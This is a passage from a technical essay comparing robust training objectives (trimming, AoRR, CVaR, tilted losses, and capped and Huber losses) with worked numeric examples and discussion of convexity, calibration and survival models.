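For the five losses at θ = 2.5 and k = 2, the threshold is λ = 1.125. The expression is then 2 × 1.125 + 4,752 = 4,754.25, which is the sum of the two largest losses. With λ = 0 it would be 4,755.625, and with λ = 10 it would be 4,763.125.

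Fan and colleagues use this formula to train with the top-k average. If each individual loss is convex in θ, the expression is convex in θ and λ together, so one can minimise over both at once without sorting the losses. The top-k sum is then also convex in θ, because it is the largest total loss of any k examples, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

AoRR needs two such terms. The losses from rank m + 1 to rank k are the k largest without the m largest, so

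(k − m) AoRR = min over λ of { kλ + Σ (ℓᵢ − λ)₊ } − min over μ of { mμ + Σ (ℓᵢ − μ)₊ }.

With m = 1 and k = 3, the first term is 4,755.375 and the second is 4,753.125. The outlier's loss is in both terms, so it cancels, leaving a difference of 2.25. Dividing by k − m = 2 gives the 1.125 in the table. Trimming only the largest losses is the case k = n, where the first term is the sum of all the losses.

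Each term is convex in θ, but their difference may not be convex. Hu and colleagues use the formula because the difference-of-convex algorithm is a standard method for minimising functions of this form.

The lack of convexity comes from giving large losses less weight than small ones. Take only two losses, a and b, and give weight w₁ to the larger and w₂ to the smaller. The weighted sum is

½(w₁ + w₂)(a + b) + ½(w₁ − w₂)|a − b|.

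The absolute value is convex, so the sum is a convex function of the losses if w₁ is at least w₂. If w₁ is smaller, the absolute value has a negative coefficient and the sum is not convex. The same holds for longer lists. Ogryczak and Tamir show that the weighted sum is convex if the weights never increase from the largest loss to the smallest, because it is then a combination of top-k sums with nonnegative coefficients. Any rank-based average that gives the largest losses less weight than smaller ones breaks this condition. Changing the aggregate loss therefore still requires choosing between convexity and excluding outliers, as with the Huber and capped losses.

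### Conditional value at risk

The top-k average has a longer history in finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, measure the risk of an investment portfolio at a chosen probability level β, usually 90%, 95% or 99%. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest amount that the loss will stay within with probability β. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the losses beyond that amount. They prove that

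CVaR = min over λ of { λ + E(ℓ − λ)₊ / (1 − β) },

where E is the expected value. For a sample of n losses, the expectation becomes an average:

min over λ of { λ + Σ (ℓᵢ − λ)₊ / (n(1 − β)) }.

Setting 1 − β = k/n turns this into the threshold formula divided by k. The average of the k largest losses is therefore the CVaR of the sample at level 1 − k/n. For the five numbers at θ = 2.5, the average of the top two, 2,377.125, is the CVaR at the 60% level. Rockafellar and Uryasev preferred CVaR to VaR partly because VaR can have many local minima and is hard to optimise, whereas CVaR is convex whenever the individual loss is. An investor also has good reason to focus on the largest losses, because they are real money, but that focus is harmful if the largest losses come from recording errors.

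Leaving out the top of the distribution as well gives the interval CVaR. You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, who credit the idea to a 2022 paper by Liu and Pang, define it as the average of the VaR between two levels a and b:

In-CVaR = (1/(b − a)) ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from a to b.

On a sample, VaR as a function of its level is a staircase. Its steps are the sorted losses, from smallest to largest, and each step has a width of 1/n. With a = 1 − k/n and b = 1 − m/n, the integral covers exactly the steps from rank k up to rank m + 1, so the interval CVaR equals AoRR. For m = 1 and k = 3 among five losses, it is the average between the 40% and 80% levels. (You and Liu count levels from the smallest loss upwards. Hu and colleagues count from the top, so their level for the same top-k average is k/n.)

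The statistical version describes what AoRR estimates as the sample grows with m/n and k/n fixed. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives the plain expected loss, and setting a = 0 and b < 1 with squared errors gives LTS. If b = ½ and a approaches ½ from below, the interval shrinks to the median loss.

You and Liu call an estimator qualitatively robust if a small change in the distribution of the data can cause only a small change in the estimate. They prove that, for a class of regression models, minimising the interval CVaR gives a qualitatively robust estimator if and only if b < 1, meaning that some of the largest losses are left out. Leaving out the smallest losses does not affect this robustness, though it may improve predictions on new data.

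### Tilted losses

A tilted loss reduces the weight of large losses gradually instead of leaving out a fixed number. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed it as a general alternative to the average. For a number t other than zero, called the tilt, the aggregate loss is

L(t) = (1/t) log( (1/n) Σ exp(tℓᵢ) ).

To compute the tilted objective, one takes the exponential of t times each loss, averages the results, takes the logarithm of that average, and divides by t. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* lists earlier uses of this formula in probability theory, in smooth approximations to the maximum, and in robust regression.

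The gradient shows how the tilt affects training. Differentiating the logarithm puts Σ exp(tℓⱼ) in the denominator, and differentiating each exponential brings out a factor t, which cancels the 1/t in front. The result is

∇L(t) = Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(tℓᵢ) / Σ exp(tℓⱼ).

The weights wᵢ add up to 1, so the gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients. If one example's loss is larger than another's by d, its weight is exp(td) times the other's. An extra 5 units of loss therefore divides an example's relative weight by about 148 when t = −1 and multiplies it by the same factor when t = 1. A negative tilt reduces the influence of outliers, while a positive tilt increases it, which can be useful when the examples with large losses belong to a rare group that matters.

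Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, give the limits. As t approaches zero, L(t) approaches the plain average, because exp(tℓ) is then close to 1 + tℓ and the logarithm of 1 plus a small number is close to that number. Keeping one more term in the approximation gives

L(t) ≈ average loss + (t/2) × variance of the losses.

A slightly negative t thus rewards a model for having unequal losses, so it can fit most examples well and a few badly.

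As t goes to plus infinity, the largest exponential dominates the sum and L(t) approaches the maximum loss. For positive t, L(t) lies between the maximum minus (log n)/t and the maximum. As t goes to minus infinity, L(t) approaches the smallest loss. The smallest loss is useless as an aggregate for the five numbers because it is zero whenever θ equals any one of them, including the 100. A negative tilt has to be strong enough to suppress the outlier, but not so strong that only the best-fitted example counts.

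The table shows the weights at θ = 2.5 for several tilts, and the θ that minimises the tilted loss:

| t | Weight of 1 and of 4 | Weight of 2 and of 3 | Weight of 100 | Best θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22 |
| −0.0001 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 13.5% | 17.35 |
| −0.001 | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 2.71 |
| −0.01 | 24.9% | 25.1% | practically 0 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 13.4% | 36.6% | practically 0 | 2.5 |
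| −10 | practically 0 | 50.0% | practically 0 | 2 or 3 |

At t = −0.001 the outlier has only 0.2% of the weight, but it still moves the fit from 2.5 to 2.71, because an example's pull on θ is its weight times its error, and the outlier's error is very large. As an outlier moves further away, its error grows in proportion to the distance, but its weight shrinks much faster, so its pull goes to zero. If the 100 became 10,000, the fit at this t would return to 2.5. An outlier at a moderate distance can therefore do more harm than a very distant one, as with the redescending losses of Tukey and Welsch.

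The stronger tilts at the other end of the table take weight away from good examples. With t = −1, the numbers 2 and 3 each have nearly three times the weight of 1 and 4, although all four are good. The fit stays at 2.5 only because the good numbers are symmetric around it. The trimmed average with m = 1 gives each of the four a weight of 25%. But trimming requires knowing the number of outliers in advance, while a single t can suppress any number of them, as long as the good examples fit much better than the outliers.

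A positive tilt preserves convexity, but a negative one can destroy it. Li and colleagues derive the second derivative of the tilted loss. With a single parameter θ, it is

L″ = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ″ + t × (weighted variance of the individual slopes ℓᵢ′).

For convex individual losses, the first term is never negative. When t is negative, the second term subtracts from it, and subtracts more when the examples differ more in the direction they would move θ. With t = −0.01, the tilted loss on the five numbers has a second valley at about θ = 100, as the capped squared error does, though the tilted loss is far lower at θ = 2.5.

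The tilted loss is smooth at every finite t if the individual losses are smooth, whereas the median and trimmed losses have kinks where examples change rank. Li and colleagues also show that a tilted loss can approximate a chosen quantile of the losses, such as the median. In their example with two-dimensional points, a suitable negative t approximately recovers the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

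The effect of t, like that of the Huber threshold, depends on the units of measurement. If the five numbers are lengths in millimetres, t = −0.01 gives a fit of 2.5 mm. Converting the data to centimetres divides every squared error by 100, so the same t has the effect that −0.0001 would have in millimetres, and the fit becomes 1.735 cm, or 17.35 mm. Trimming and AoRR with the squared error give the same fit in either unit, because scaling all the losses by the same positive number does not change their ranks.

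## Is an aggregate objective really different from a changed individual loss?

Changing the aggregate and changing the individual loss can produce the same fit. A tilted loss with a negative t has the same best fit as a plain sum of altered individual losses, and every best fit under a capped loss is also a best fit under trimming for some m. The main remaining difference is that a capped loss has a fixed cut-off, while the cut-off in trimming and AoRR depends on the whole sample.

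We can see the links between these methods by adding one variable per example to ordinary training. Each variable can correct or discount its example, but doing so adds a penalty to the objective. Different penalties lead to different robust methods.

### The Huber loss as squared error with corrections

Suppose that training may correct each response before fitting the model, and that each unit of correction costs δ. If the error on an example is r and the correction is γ, the example costs

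½(r − γ)² + δ|γ|.

Take a positive r. A little more correction reduces the first term at a rate of r − γ, which is the error still left, and raises the second at a rate of δ. Correcting therefore pays only while the remaining error is larger than δ. An example with |r| ≤ δ gets no correction and costs ½r². For a larger error, the best correction leaves exactly δ, and the cost is

½δ² + δ(|r| − δ) = δ|r| − ½δ².

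These are the two pieces of the Huber loss, so choosing θ and all the corrections together gives the Huber fit. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) proves this for linear regression and extends it to Huber's criterion for jointly estimating the coefficients and the scale σ. It credits less general versions to Gannaz and Antoniadis.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, with δ = 1.5 and θ = 3, the corrections turn the 100 into 4.5 and the 1 into 1.5. The corrected numbers are 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5, and their ordinary mean is 3. The outlier is still the largest number, and the procedure has also changed the 1, which was not an outlier.

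She and Owen show that an example's error is always the sum of its correction and its pull on the fit. For the value 100, the error of 97 is a correction of 95.5 plus a pull of 1.5. The pull would disappear only if the correction removed the whole error. That never happens when the penalty is proportional to the size of the correction, because removing the last δ of error increases the penalty by δ² and reduces the squared-error loss by only ½δ².

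If the penalty is instead a constant c for any correction, whatever its size, the best choice is either no correction, which gives a loss of ½r², or a complete one, which gives a loss of c. The example's loss is then min(½r², c), which is the capped squared error. A completely corrected example fits perfectly at any θ, so a complete correction amounts to dropping the example.

The form of the penalty on corrections can matter more than its size. Yiyuan She and Art Owen tested two forms on an artificial data set of 75 observations, including ten outliers and four good observations with extreme inputs. With a penalty proportional to the size of each correction, the method wrongly corrected the four good observations by 7.6 to 9.7 units and left all ten outliers alone. They found that changing the size of this penalty would not have solved the problem. The version that makes only complete corrections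 picked out exactly the ten outliers and estimated their shifts at 9.7 to 10.8 units, where the true shift was 10.

### Dropping examples for a fee or for free

A cap on any other individual loss works the same way: training can drop an example for a fee of c. Let Tₘ(θ) be the sum of the n − m smallest losses. Dropping the m worst examples then costs Tₘ(θ) + cm in total, and

Σ min(ℓᵢ, c) = min over m of { Tₘ(θ) + cm }.

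At a given θ, the best m is the number of losses above c. Trimming instead fixes m in advance and minimises Tₘ(θ), so it can drop m losses without penalty but no more than m.

*Outlier-Robust Estimation* (Antonante, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2020) uses the version with a penalty for each rejection in robotics, where wrongly matched features in sensor data can produce a completely wrong measurement. Its truncated least squares objective sums the squared errors of the measurements it keeps and adds a penalty of ε² for each one it rejects. If the number of rejections is fixed, the penalties add up to a constant and the problem becomes least trimmed squares.

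They also show that truncated least squares is maximum likelihood estimation when the error density is normal up to ε and flat from there to some upper limit. The Huber loss instead corresponds to tails that decline exponentially. With flat tails, an error of 90 is as likely as an error of 100, so moving the fit closer to a distant outlier gains nothing.

The formula above implies that if θ* globally minimizes the capped total and exactly m losses exceed c at θ*, then θ* also solves the trimmed problem for that m.

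To prove this, note that the capped total at θ* is Tₘ(θ*) + cm, because the m largest losses count as c each. At any other θ, the capped total is at most Tₘ(θ) + cm, because it is the minimum over all possible numbers of drops. Since no θ has a lower capped total than θ*,

Tₘ(θ*) + cm ≤ Σ min(ℓᵢ(θ), c) ≤ Tₘ(θ) + cm.

Subtracting cm leaves Tₘ(θ*) ≤ Tₘ(θ), so θ* is a best trimmed fit.

*The Trimmed Lasso* (Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder, 2017) derives the same link for penalties that push regression coefficients towards zero. It compares a penalty that caps each coefficient's contribution with one that exempts a fixed number of the largest coefficients. The algebra is the same with losses in place of coefficients.

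Let V(m) be the lowest value of Tₘ(θ) over all θ. The capped fit minimises V(m) + cm. For the five numbers and half the squared error, V(0) = 3,805, V(1) = 2.5, V(2) = 1, V(3) = 0.25 and V(4) = 0. Dropping one number lowers V by 3,802.5, dropping a second lowers it by a further 1.5, a third by 0.75 and a fourth by 0.25. Each dropped number also adds c to the total, so with any cap between 1.5 and 3,802.5 it is best to drop only one. The capped fit is therefore 2.5, the same as with trimming one. The exact cap hardly matters when the gap between good examples and outliers is this wide.

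### Example weights and self-paced learning

Training can also drop an example partly, by giving it a weight v between 0 and 1. If lowering the weight to v costs p(v), the example contributes

min over v of { vℓ + p(v) }.

For each fixed v, the expression in braces is a straight line in ℓ with slope v. The lowest of many such lines is a concave function of ℓ, and its slope at any point is the best weight there. Each choice of p therefore corresponds to a particular change of the individual loss:

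| Method | Price p(v) | Best weight v | Resulting loss | Price of removing an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped loss | c(1 − v) | 1 if ℓ ≤ c, otherwise 0 | min(ℓ, c) | c |
| Huber loss, with ℓ = ½r² | ½δ²(1/v − 1) | min(1, δ/√(2ℓ)) | Huber loss | infinite |
| Exponential weights | c(v log v − v + 1) | exp(−ℓ/c) | c(1 − exp(−ℓ/c)) | c |

In the Huber example above, the 100 has a weight of 1.5/97, or about 1.5%, and the 1 has a weight of 75%. The weighted mean of the five numbers is again 3.

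Researchers in several fields arrived at this equivalence, which is known in computer vision as the Black–Rangarajan duality. *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (2019) states it for squared errors and notes that roboticists had often used the weighted form without recognising the connection, choosing the penalty on the weights by rule of thumb. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) modifies the duality so that the weights multiply the user's original loss, such as cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers that output probabilities. A robust individual loss can therefore be a function applied to the original loss, which weakens the objection that changing the individual loss means giving up the one that suits the application.

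Machine learning has its own version, called self-paced learning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2010. It imitates a student who starts with easy material. Fan, He and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Paced Learning*, describe the original rule: keep every example whose loss is at most λ, refit the model to those examples, and repeat. Raising λ in stages then brings in harder examples. At a fixed λ, the rule minimises

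Σ (vᵢℓᵢ − λvᵢ)

over the model and the weights in turn. The best weight is 1 if ℓᵢ ≤ λ and 0 otherwise, so an example contributes either ℓᵢ − λ or 0. That is min(ℓᵢ, λ) − λ, which is the capped loss with c = λ minus a constant.

On the five numbers, with λ = 2 and a starting value of θ = 3, the rule keeps 1, 2, 3 and 4 and moves θ to their mean, 2.5. θ stays there until λ passes 4,753.125, the loss on the 100. The rule then keeps all five numbers, and θ jumps to 22. Self-paced learning therefore resists outliers only if λ stops rising before it passes their losses.

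For several years it was unclear what self-paced learning as a whole was minimising. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, proved that its alternating steps are a majorisation–minimisation algorithm for a hidden objective. At each iteration, such an algorithm minimises an upper bound that equals the objective at the current model. Here the bound is the weighted sum of losses plus a constant, and it holds because a concave function never rises above its tangent.

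This showed that the hidden objective never increases, but not where the procedure ends up. Ma, Liu and Meng (*On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective*, 2017) proved that, under mild conditions, any point where the procedure settles is a critical point of the hidden objective, though it may not be the best fit. Their theorem requires weights that change continuously with the loss, so it covers exponential weights but not the original keep-or-drop rule. Liu, Ma and colleagues (*Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory*, 2018) later proved the equivalence for the objective itself, regardless of the algorithm used to minimise it.

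### Tilted losses as individual losses

The exponential weights in the table lead directly to tilted losses. For a negative t, the formula of Li and colleagues becomes

L(t) = −(1/|t|) log( (1/n) Σ exp(−|t|ℓᵢ) ).

The logarithm rises with the sum inside it, and the minus sign reverses the direction. Minimising L(t) is therefore the same as maximising Σ exp(−|t|ℓᵢ), which is the same as minimising

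Σ (1 − exp(−|t|ℓᵢ)).

This is a plain sum over examples. Dividing each term by |t| doesn't change the best fit and gives the last row of the table, with c = 1/|t|. Each altered loss is close to ℓᵢ when ℓᵢ is small and levels off at 1/|t|, so a tilt of −0.01 acts as a smooth cap at 100.

When the individual loss is half the squared error, the altered loss is exactly the Welsch loss with a scale constant of 1/√|t|, which is 10 for t = −0.01. Fitting one number to a data set with this loss means finding the peak of a smoothed histogram, with a normal curve of width 1/√|t| centred on each data point. The outlier has a small peak of its own, which explains the second valley in the loss near 100.

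For positive tilts, minimising the tilted loss is also equivalent to minimising a sum over examples, Σ exp(tℓᵢ). More generally, minimising an increasing function of a sum of separately transformed losses gives the same fit as minimising the sum itself. The best fits under the tilted loss are therefore those of ERM with a different individual loss.

The two forms still differ in practice. Their gradients point in the same direction but have different lengths, so a step size that suits one may not suit the other. If training also penalizes the model's weights, the same penalty strength no longer gives the same fit in both forms. A strength of κ in the tilted form corresponds to κ Σ exp(−|t|ℓᵢ) in the sum (with each term divided by |t|), and the factor multiplying κ depends on the fit.

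### Thresholds that depend on the sample

AoRR also looks like an individual loss if one holds its two thresholds fixed. In the threshold formula, λ separates the k largest losses from the rest and μ separates the m largest. The part that depends on an individual example is

(ℓ − λ)₊ − (ℓ − μ)₊.

This is 0 for losses up to λ, ℓ − λ for losses between λ and μ, and μ − λ for all larger losses. Hu and colleagues make this point themselves and illustrate it with the logistic loss log₂(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the margin, and thresholds of 0.4 and 1.3. Examples with a margin above about 1.14 then have a loss of 0, and those with a margin below about −0.38 have a loss of 0.9, however badly they are misclassified. The capped hinge loss has a similar shape, flat at each end and sloped in between. If the individual loss is the hinge loss and λ = 0, the expression is exactly the hinge loss capped at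 μ.

Hu and colleagues add that AoRR as a whole is not a sum of individual losses, because λ and μ depend on all the examples. The simplest case is trimming, where k = n and only μ matters:

Tₘ(θ) = max over μ of { Σ min(ℓᵢ, μ) − mμ }.

The maximum occurs when μ lies between the m-th and (m + 1)-th largest losses. Trimming therefore amounts to capping the losses at a level that training recomputes at every θ.

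With the five numbers and m = 1, any cap between 1.125 and 4,753.125 gives the maximum when θ = 2.5. At the ordinary mean, θ = 22, the cap has to lie between 220.5 and 3,042. A search that starts there succeeds with trimming because the trimming threshold rises above the losses on the four good numbers, whereas it fails with a fixed cap of 2.

No fixed individual loss can reproduce this behaviour for all data. Suppose that some function φ did, so that Σ φ(ℓᵢ) always ranked models in the same order as trimming one example. Three examples with losses 0, 0 and a have a trimmed sum of 0 for every a, so φ(0) + φ(0) + φ(a) would also have to be the same for every a, which makes φ constant. But then Σ φ(ℓᵢ) would be the same for losses of 0, 0 and 5 as for losses of 0, 5 and 5, even though their trimmed sums are 0 and 5.

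### A scale or a count

A fixed cap and a fixed number of drops respond differently when the data change. The table compares the best fits, using half the squared error:

| Data | Cap at c = 2 | Trimming one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 1,000 | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 1,000 | 25 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 100, 101 | 2.5 | 22 |

In the second row, every number is ten times larger, as if someone had switched from centimetres to millimetres. All squared errors grow by a factor of 100, but the cap is still 2. No θ is now within 2 units of more than one number, so the best capped fit matches one number exactly and has a loss of 2 on each of the other four, for a total of 8. Matching the outlier gives the same total as matching any other number. The cap would have to rise above 150 to give 25 again. Trimming needs no adjustment because the ranks stay the same.

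The third row adds a second outlier, 101, to the original data. Trimming removes only the 101, so the 100 still pulls the fit to 22. With the capped loss, the second outlier only adds another constant to the objective, so the fit stays at 2.5.

With two free drops, trimming would give 2.5 as well. But no cap can reproduce the fit from trimming one. The table shows the total cost V(m) + cm for these six numbers with three different caps, and the lowest total for each cap is in bold:

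| Drops m | Best θ | V(m) | c = 2 | c = 3,100 | c = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.17 | 6,405.4 | 6,405.4 | 6,405.4 | **6,405.4** |
| 1 | 22 | 3,805 | 3,807 | 6,905 | 8,805 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **6.5** | **6,202.5** | 10,002.5 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 | 7 | 9,301 | 15,001 |

Dropping the first outlier reduces the loss by 2,600.4, and dropping the second reduces it by a further 3,802.5, because the two outliers reinforce each other and removing only one has little effect. Dropping exactly one would be best only if the penalty c were at most 2,600.4, to justify the first drop, and at least 3,802.5, to rule out the second. No value of c meets both conditions, so the best number of drops goes from two to zero as c rises past about 3,201.

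Bertsimas and colleagues give the general condition for their capped and trimmed penalties. A trimmed solution also solves a matching capped problem if and only if the sequence of best values is strictly convex at the number of exemptions the trimmed problem allows. Here the sequence is not convex at m = 1, because V(1) = 3,805 is above 3,204, the midpoint between V(0) and V(2). With a cap of 3,100, θ = 22 is a local minimum where an algorithm could get stuck, but the best fit is θ = 2.5.

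On any given data set, trimming with every possible m yields all the fits that a cap can yield, and sometimes others. The aggregate approach is more flexible in this limited sense, but the extra fit in this example, 22, is not a useful one.

In practice, the two approaches differ in what the user has to know. Setting a cap requires knowing how large a loss a good example can have, while trimming requires knowing how many examples, or what share of them, are bad. Which is easier to know depends on the application. Antonante and colleagues mention a robot whose measurement noise increases after months of use because of a flat tyre. A cap set at the factory would then start to reject good measurements, while dropping a fixed number of measurements would not. But if a sensor failed and produced more wrong measurements than before, the fixed number would be too small.

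A third option, the "minimally trimmed squares" of Antonante and colleagues, rejects as few measurements as possible while keeping the sum of squared errors on the rest below a chosen bound. It rejects as many measurements as truncated least squares does if the bound equals the sum of squared errors on the measurements that truncated least squares keeps.

Otherwise the results can differ. In their example, the true value is 0, the measurements are 0, 0 and 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The method uses a bound of 11.35 on the total squared error, which would hold 99% of the time for three good measurements. It can therefore keep all three and return 4/3, with a total squared error of 10.67. Truncated least squares with ε = 2.58 adds a penalty of 6.66 for a rejected measurement. Rejecting the 4 reduces the squared error by 10.67, which is more than the penalty, so truncated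 least squares rejects it and returns 0.

Estimating the scale from the data also makes a cap independent of the units. A common robust estimate is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median, which is 1.48 for the original five numbers. Capping at errors of 2.5 times this scale gives c = 6.9 and a fit of 2.5. When the numbers are ten times larger, the cap rises to 687 and the fit is 25. When the 101 is added to the original data, the cap rises to 27.5 and the fit stays at 2.5. This cap handles both changes, but it depends on the whole sample, so strictly speaking it is no longer a change to the individual loss alone.

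## What does the application gain when the individual loss is left unchanged?

Leaving the individual loss unchanged gives the application an objective that works with many kinds of model and, in classification, usually still leads to the right labels. But the results can mean something different even when the loss formula stays the same. Trimming the log loss, for example, makes its probability estimates too extreme, and capping it can do the same. For some problems, such as predicting the performance of large language models from that of smaller ones, a robust individual loss is the natural choice from the start.

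### One rule for many losses

Hu and colleagues use AoRR with the logistic and hinge losses for two classes, and with the softmax loss, which extends the logistic loss, for more than two. The objective and the training algorithm stay the same for all three losses. The algorithm requires only that each individual loss is convex in the model's parameters and that its slope can be computed. The Huber loss, by contrast, acts on a numerical error, so it has no direct counterpart for class labels.

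A general cap, min(ℓ, c), can be applied to any loss as easily as trimming, but the right value of c depends on the loss. A cap of 2 takes effect at margins below −1 with the hinge loss, below −1.85 with the logistic loss (in natural logarithms) and below −0.41 with the squared loss (1 − z)². Switching losses therefore requires a new cap, whereas a rule to trim the worst 5% of examples can stay the same. If the model is the same, trimming leaves out the same examples under the hinge and logistic losses, because both losses increase as the margin of a badly classified example decreases.

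The application is free to keep its individual loss, but some losses work poorly with trimming. The squared loss, for example, is zero at a margin of 1 and rises on both sides, so an example with a margin of 5 has a loss of 16, the same as one with a margin of −3. Trimming or capping would discard the confidently correct example as readily as the badly misclassified one.

### The Cox loss

Some losses do not split into one term per example. The best-known example is the loss of the Cox model in survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The model gives each patient a risk score f(x). When a patient dies, it assigns everyone still under observation a probability of being the one who died, proportional to exp(f(x)). The Cox loss is the sum, over all deaths, of the negative log probability assigned to the patient who died. Each death's term therefore depends on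 the scores of all the patients still under observation at that time.

Suppose that four patients die at times 1 to 4. The scores of A, B and C match the order of their deaths, but D has the highest score and, through a recording error, the longest survival:

| Patient | Time of death | Score | Loss term | Loss term without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3.07 | 0.41 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4.02 | 0.31 |
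| C | 3 | 0 | 5.01 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Total | | | 12.10 | 0.72 |

D's term is zero because nobody else is at risk by then. D's high score instead raises the other three terms by making the deaths of A, B and C look improbable. Capping would therefore limit the wrong terms, and trimming the largest would remove C's term but leave D in the calculation for A and B. So the Cox loss is as much of a problem for AoRR as for a capped loss, since both start from a list of separate losses.

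Weights on the patients solve this problem. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, write the loss as

L(q, θ) = −Σ qᵢdᵢ [ f(xᵢ) − log Σ qⱼ exp(f(xⱼ)) ].

Here qᵢ is the weight of patient i, and dᵢ is 1 for an observed death and 0 for a patient who left the study alive. The inner sum runs over the patients still under observation at patient i's time. Each patient's weight multiplies the patient's own term and also appears inside the logarithms of other patients' terms. Setting D's weight to zero removes D from both places and gives the last column of the table.

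To limit the effect of outliers, Kim and colleagues choose the weights that make the loss smallest, subject to two conditions. The weights must add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/(n(1 − ε)), where ε is the assumed share of outliers. If the loss splits into separate terms, the total is linear in the weights. The best choice then gives the maximum weight to the examples with the smallest losses and nothing to the worst share ε, which is trimming. The Cox loss isn't linear in the weights, so sorting no longer finds the best ones. Kim and colleagues search for them with gradients instead, which take into account how each patient's weight affects everyone else's term. (The method also has a second set of weights, which protects rare groups of patients.)

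A gradient search can still remove the wrong patient. In the example, removing D lowers the loss by 11.38, compared with 5.02 for removing C. At equal weights, however, the slope of the loss is 5.03 for C's weight and 3.90 for D's, so a small first step would reduce C's weight more. D dominates the other patients' terms until its weight is almost zero, so reducing it slightly gains little. The convergence analysis by Kim and colleagues is local and doesn't rule out such mistakes.

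In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used METABRIC, a breast cancer data set. They took the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk and gave them new survival times, as if their risk were low. Among linear models, a standard Cox model then ranked 61.8% of comparable patient pairs in the right order, a robust Cox estimator from 1996 ranked 66.5%, and the new method ranked 68.4%. But the new method's survival probabilities were the least accurate, with an integrated Brier score (lower is better) of 0.184, against 0.176 for the standard model and 0.167 for the older robust one. The weights that protect rare groups may explain part of this, but the experiment shows that a model can rank patients better and still give less accurate probabilities.

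### Which label the model predicts

The hinge and logistic losses are substitutes for the 0–1 loss, so a robust version of either should still lead to the classifier with the fewest errors. That classifier, the Bayes rule, predicts the more probable label at each input. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it, with unlimited data and a free choice of scoring function, gives scores with the same sign as the Bayes rule.

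Hu and colleagues prove that AoRR has this property if the individual loss, as a function of the margin, is convex, never increases, and has a negative slope at zero. The proof also requires that the two thresholds separating the retained losses from the rest satisfy 0 ≤ λ < μ. The hinge and logistic losses meet the conditions on the individual loss. The squared loss doesn't, because it increases beyond a margin of 1, and they remark that AoRR then isn't guaranteed to be calibrated.

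The plain average needs no such exception for the squared loss. If the label at some input is +1 with probability η, the score that minimizes the expected squared loss is 2η − 1, which is positive exactly when η is above one half. The condition for AoRR therefore leaves fewer individual losses with a guarantee.

AoRR with the squared loss can still predict the right label when it fails the condition. Suppose η is above one half and compare a positive score f with −f. The score f has the smaller loss, (1 − f)², on the more common label and the larger loss, (1 + f)², on the rarer one, and −f swaps the two. Cutting both losses off at fixed thresholds can't reverse their order, so f does at least as well as −f. The best score is therefore positive as long as λ is below 1, the loss at a score of zero.

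The theorem's guarantee is also limited. The theorem assumes that optimal thresholds exist and holds them fixed while the scores vary, because the joint problem is too difficult to analyse. It guarantees only that at least one of the best scores has the right sign. Its Bayes rule is defined by the distribution that produced the training data, including the outliers, so if most labels at some input are wrong, the calibrated answer is wrong too.

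Capped losses have similar guarantees. Wu and Liu proved consistency for the truncated hinge loss, and *Robust Classification via Support Vector Machines* (2021) cites results for the ordinary hinge loss and for a large set of truncated losses. For the hinge loss capped at c = 2, the expected loss at scores f between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2η − 1)f, which falls as f rises if η is above one half. From f = 1 onwards it stays at 2(1 − η), so every score of 1 or more is optimal and has the right sign. On this test, leaving the individual loss unchanged has no advantage over capping it.

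### What happens to probabilities

Many applications need a probability as well as a label. A doctor may treat a 60% risk differently from a 95% risk, though both are more likely than not. If a model gives probability p to "yes", the log loss is −ln p when the outcome is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no. This loss suits such applications because its average is lowest when p equals the actual frequency of yes.

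Suppose nine of ten outcomes are yes, and a model has a single parameter p, its predicted probability of yes. ERM gives p = 0.9, with a total loss of 3.25, of which the one no contributes 2.30. Trimming one loss removes the no. The remaining nine outcomes are all yes, so the best p is 1, with a total loss of zero.

Capping the loss at c can also move the best estimate from 0.9 to 1. At p = 1, the nine yes outcomes have zero loss and the no outcome has loss c, so the total is c. The best estimate is therefore 1 if c is below about 3.25, the uncapped total at p = 0.9. A higher cap leaves the estimate at 0.9.

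The tilted loss distorts the estimate more gradually. For a tilt t between −1 and 0, setting the derivative to zero shows that the fitted odds are the observed odds raised to the power 1/(1 − |t|). With t = −0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. At t = −1 or below, the estimate is exactly 1. The table compares the estimates and their expected log loss on new data, assuming that 90% of new outcomes are yes:

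| Objective | Estimate of p | Expected log loss on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Cap at c = 4 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Tilted, t = −0.5 | 0.988 | 0.452 |
| Cap at c = 3 | 1 | infinite |
| Trimming one | 1 | infinite |

The expected loss is infinite at p = 1 because that estimate assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs one time in ten. All five estimates predict the same label, so classification calibration does not detect the problem. If the no was a misrecorded yes, an estimate of 1 would be right, but we can't tell that from the ten outcomes alone.

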